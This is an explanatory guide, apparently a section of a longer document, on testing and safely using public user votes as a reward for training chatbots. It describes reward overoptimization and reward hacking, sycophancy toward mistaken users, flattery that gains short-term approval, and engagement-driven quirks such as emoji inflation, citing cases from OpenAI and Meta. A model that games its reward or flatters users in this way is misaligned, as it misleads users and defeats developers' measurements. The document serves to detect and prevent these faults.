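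Experts know less than the user about what the user needed, and their standards can shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could push many paid raters' preferences in the same direction. They propose ways to test this but have no results yet. A simple precaution is to mix in some answers that the same people judged months earlier and check whether their verdicts have changed.

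Some faults become clear only when the user acts on an answer. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people rated chatbot answers twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their ratings of trust shifted most clearly. Some people changed their ratings after running the model's code or trying its advice, and others after checking another source, though checking sometimes confirmed their first view.

Coding products can measure later outcomes without asking users. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new model for its Copilot assistant raised the acceptance rate of suggestions by 12% and the number of characters that programmers accepted and kept by 20%. Kept characters are the better measure of usefulness, but longer suggestions can also raise the count, and kept code isn't always correct. It would be more informative to check whether the code still passes its tests a week later.

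For advice or writing, the developer can ask users a week later whether they still approve. It should ask those who gave a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or no rating, because approval among the thumbs-up group alone can only fall. It should also assign the two styles at random and try to reach everyone who received either one, including people who have stopped using the product. If style A gets better ratings both on the day and a week later, it is a reasonable candidate for a reward. If it gets better ratings only on the day, the developer should use the later ratings or not reward the style at all.

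### Training with and without the feedback

The next test is to train three small models that differ only in their data. The first is trained on the developer's existing data, and the second on that data plus the public's prompts, answers and votes. The third is trained on the same data as the second, except that paid raters choose the winning answers to the public's prompts. If the second and third models improve equally on the first, the public's votes are a cheap substitute for paid ones. If only the third improves, the developer should use the public's prompts and discard the votes. The developer should repeat each run with different random starting points, because the same recipe can produce slightly different models.

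The test also has to cover how hard the developer trains. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people, so they always knew an answer's "true" score. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and then optimised answers against those. The true score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising. When they generated many answers and picked the one with the highest score, the improvement followed

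true gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results, and d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gain is largest when d is α/(2β) and falls to zero when d reaches α/β.

A developer can look for this peak by saving several versions during training and having people judge each one. A small model may give a useful early estimate, because Gao and colleagues' models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. But those experiments used GPT-3 models and a simulated judge, so the developer should check the estimate on the full-sized model. A trial also needs enough data, because their reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A failed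 trial with 500 votes therefore wouldn't show that the votes were bad.

Many developers rely on a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty only stopped the model earlier. It didn't produce better answers at any given distance from the starting point, so it doesn't replace independent judgments of when to stop.

More data allows only slightly harder training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports a similar simulation with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The paper's theory implies that doubling the comparisons lets a developer choose the best of at most about twice as many candidate answers before further selection makes the answers worse. The pattern held even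 when random noise reversed a third of the comparisons, but the simulated voters had no shared bias.

### Judging the trial fairly

The people who judge the trained models should be different from the people who supplied the votes. If a few enthusiasts who love bullet points cast many of the votes, and their votes appear in both the training data and the test, a reward model that has learned to favor bullet points will look accurate. The developer therefore has to split the data by person rather than by vote.

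Testing with only one judgment per pair can make a real improvement hard to see. Nie and colleagues had three raters compare each pair of answers. When they tested reward models against one randomly chosen rater, training raised the accuracy of their main type of model from 59% to at most 60%. On pairs where all three raters agreed, accuracy rose from 67% to 71%. Testing only on unanimous pairs leaves out questions people really disagree on, so the developer should report both results.

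The test data should also be recent. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on data up to October 2024. It predicted 64% of raters' choices in that month's live conversations, but only 51% in November's, barely better than guessing. Both the conversations and the models had probably changed.

An AI judge is cheaper than human judges, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that it can miss real improvements. For tasks such as coding, running the answers is a better test.

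### Consent, privacy and cost

Several of these tests need more information than a click provides. Experts have to read conversations, and asking someone again a week later requires a link between the person and their answer. Someone who agrees to automated training may not want a stranger to read about their divorce, so the developer should ask for each permission separately. The developer can label each conversation with a random code and delete the code after the follow-up.

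Meta removes identifying details before annotators see a conversation, but software can miss a combination of facts that identifies someone. People who allow others to read their conversations may also differ from people who refuse. A developer can check for this without reading any conversations, by comparing the two groups' ratings. If few people give permission for conversations about subjects such as health, it may be better to pay raters to judge answers to invented prompts, even though such prompts are less realistic.

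Cost can also favour paid raters. Suppose an expert judgment costs $10, a follow-up reply from someone who had given no feedback costs $5, and an ordinary paid judgment costs $2. Having experts check 1,000 answers and obtaining 400 follow-up replies would cost $12,000, enough to buy 6,000 ordinary paid judgments. A set of 100,000 free votes would be about 17 times as large, but under Aouad and colleagues' rule, this would raise the best achievable gain by only about 15%, even if the free votes were just as good.

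Quantity is therefore a weak reason to use public feedback. A better reason is that users ask about things raters would not think of, and they know what they wanted from the answer. A company whose chatbot only handles parcel deliveries should probably pay raters for judgments and use public complaints to find faults. For a general assistant used by millions of people, the tests are a small expense.

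### Adding the reward in small steps

Feedback that passes these tests can still cause harm when used as a reward, so its weight in training should start low and be capped. When Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot to earn hearts from users, the heavier weight on hearts did more damage, but even the lighter one made the chatbot say goodbye more often.

The same weight can have different effects in different systems. If approval scores vary ten times as much as accuracy scores, an approval weight of 0.1 has as much influence as an accuracy weight of 1. The developer should put the scores on the same scale before setting a limit, and then train versions at several weights, including zero.

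A developer should also track qualities that it doesn't reward, such as accuracy on questions with known answers, agreement with users who are wrong, and the number of follow-up questions, because correcting the reward model isn't enough. Nie and colleagues removed all emoji from answers before scoring them, so the reward model couldn't favour emoji. The average number of emoji per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 in 120 training steps, apparently because the model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. They noticed the increase because they were counting emoji in the original answers.

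The number of users should rise in steps as well. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, describe how LinkedIn, which ran more than 5,000 experiments a year, introduces changes:

1. Give the change to a small share of users to catch serious harm.
2. Once the risk looks small, give it to half of them for at least a week to measure its effect.
3. If the servers might not cope, increase the share briefly before giving it to everyone.
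4. For some changes, keep about 5% of users on the old version for more than a month.

Xu and colleagues warn against keeping a change at a small share of users in the hope of a clear result. An even split gives the most precise comparison. With the same total number of users, the standard error of the comparison is 2.3 times as large when only 5% get the change. The first step should therefore be short, and the developer shouldn't treat it as evidence that the change is good.

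### Keeping some users on the old model

A week is long enough to judge most changes to a product. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who agreed that an effect rarely changes direction over time. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But early results can still be misleading about the size of an effect. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft test with about 300,000 users in each group. A page announcing new features significantly reduced page views in the first week, but no significant difference remained by the end of the third.

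The exceptions matter more for chatbots, because many of them involve the quality of content. Facebook switched off some of its ranking penalties, including one for clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. Like clickbait, flattery may please people at first but lose its appeal later. A developer that rewards a model for users' approval should therefore keep a random group of users on the old model for several months, especially if the new one differs in tone.

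Each later release adds changes, so after six months the comparison measures their combined effect. To isolate the effect of the reward, the developer can give another group a version with the same updates but without the public's ratings as a reward. If an update fixes a dangerous fault, people on the old model should get the fix too.

Users can be active without benefiting, so the developer should also ask randomly chosen members of both groups whether earlier answers helped and have experts check a sample of answers from each model.

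### Deciding in advance when to stop

People who have spent months on a release will find reasons to explain away a bad result, so they should write the stopping rules before they see any results. OpenAI had no such rule for sycophancy and released its GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts.

An unusually good score on the reward can be a reason to stop. The twelfth version of Meta's character model beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time according to a reward model trained on user traffic, but only 43.7% according to one trained on internal traffic. When real people used it, one measure of engagement fell by 2.9% and the other hardly moved. Meta then decided that these win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement grew again. The limit is based on one failure in a product that aims for engagement, so it isn't a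 reliable guide for other developers. Disagreement between two separately trained reward models is a more general warning sign.

Reasonable rules for an assistant might be to stop if

- accuracy on known questions falls by more than one point,
- the model agrees with mistaken users more often than the old one does,
- approval after a week falls by more than two points, or
- expert testers report a serious problem that nobody has explained.

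The developer also needs enough data to notice when a rule applies. Suppose 70% of users still approve of the old model's answers after a week. With 2,000 replies from each group, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, and a true fall of two points would not be statistically significant about seven times in ten. With 10,000 replies from each group, that would happen about one time in eight. If the developer can't get that many replies, it should go ahead only if it has evidence that approval has held up, not just because it hasn't detected a fall.

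Someone outside the team that built the model should have the authority to stop the release, and the previous version should be ready to restore. The table lists the main faults with their signs, tests and remedies.

| Fault | Visible sign | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers differ from other users | Their ratings change when the button moves | Ask a random sample and pursue some who don't answer | Train on the sample's ratings, or reweight using measured response rates |
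| A few people dominate | A small share of accounts casts most votes | Recalculate with equal weight for each person | Limit each person's total weight |
| Careless clicking | Very fast votes | Gold items and repeated questions | Give unreliable votes less weight and collect more |
| Planted false claims | Many similar ratings on a rare subject | Check the facts in highly rated answers | Remove the ratings and delay training on new ones |
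| Preference for length or formatting | Longer answers usually win | Show the same content in two styles | Adjust for style when training the reward model |
| Approval of wrong answers | Liked answers contain as many errors as disliked ones | Blind expert review | Reward accuracy separately |
| Flattery | High approval that later fades | Ask again after a week | Use the later rating |
| Real disagreement | Groups of users consistently prefer different answers | Ask the same people again and compare groups | Personalise, or score each group separately |
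| Outdated ratings | The reward model predicts new votes poorly | Test it on the latest month's votes | Retrain on recent ratings |
| Training too hard on the reward | The reward rises while other measures fall | Have new people judge versions saved during training | Use an earlier version or a lower weight |
| Harm that appears late | Users of the old model do better after some months | Keep a random group on the old model | Restore the old model and change the reward |
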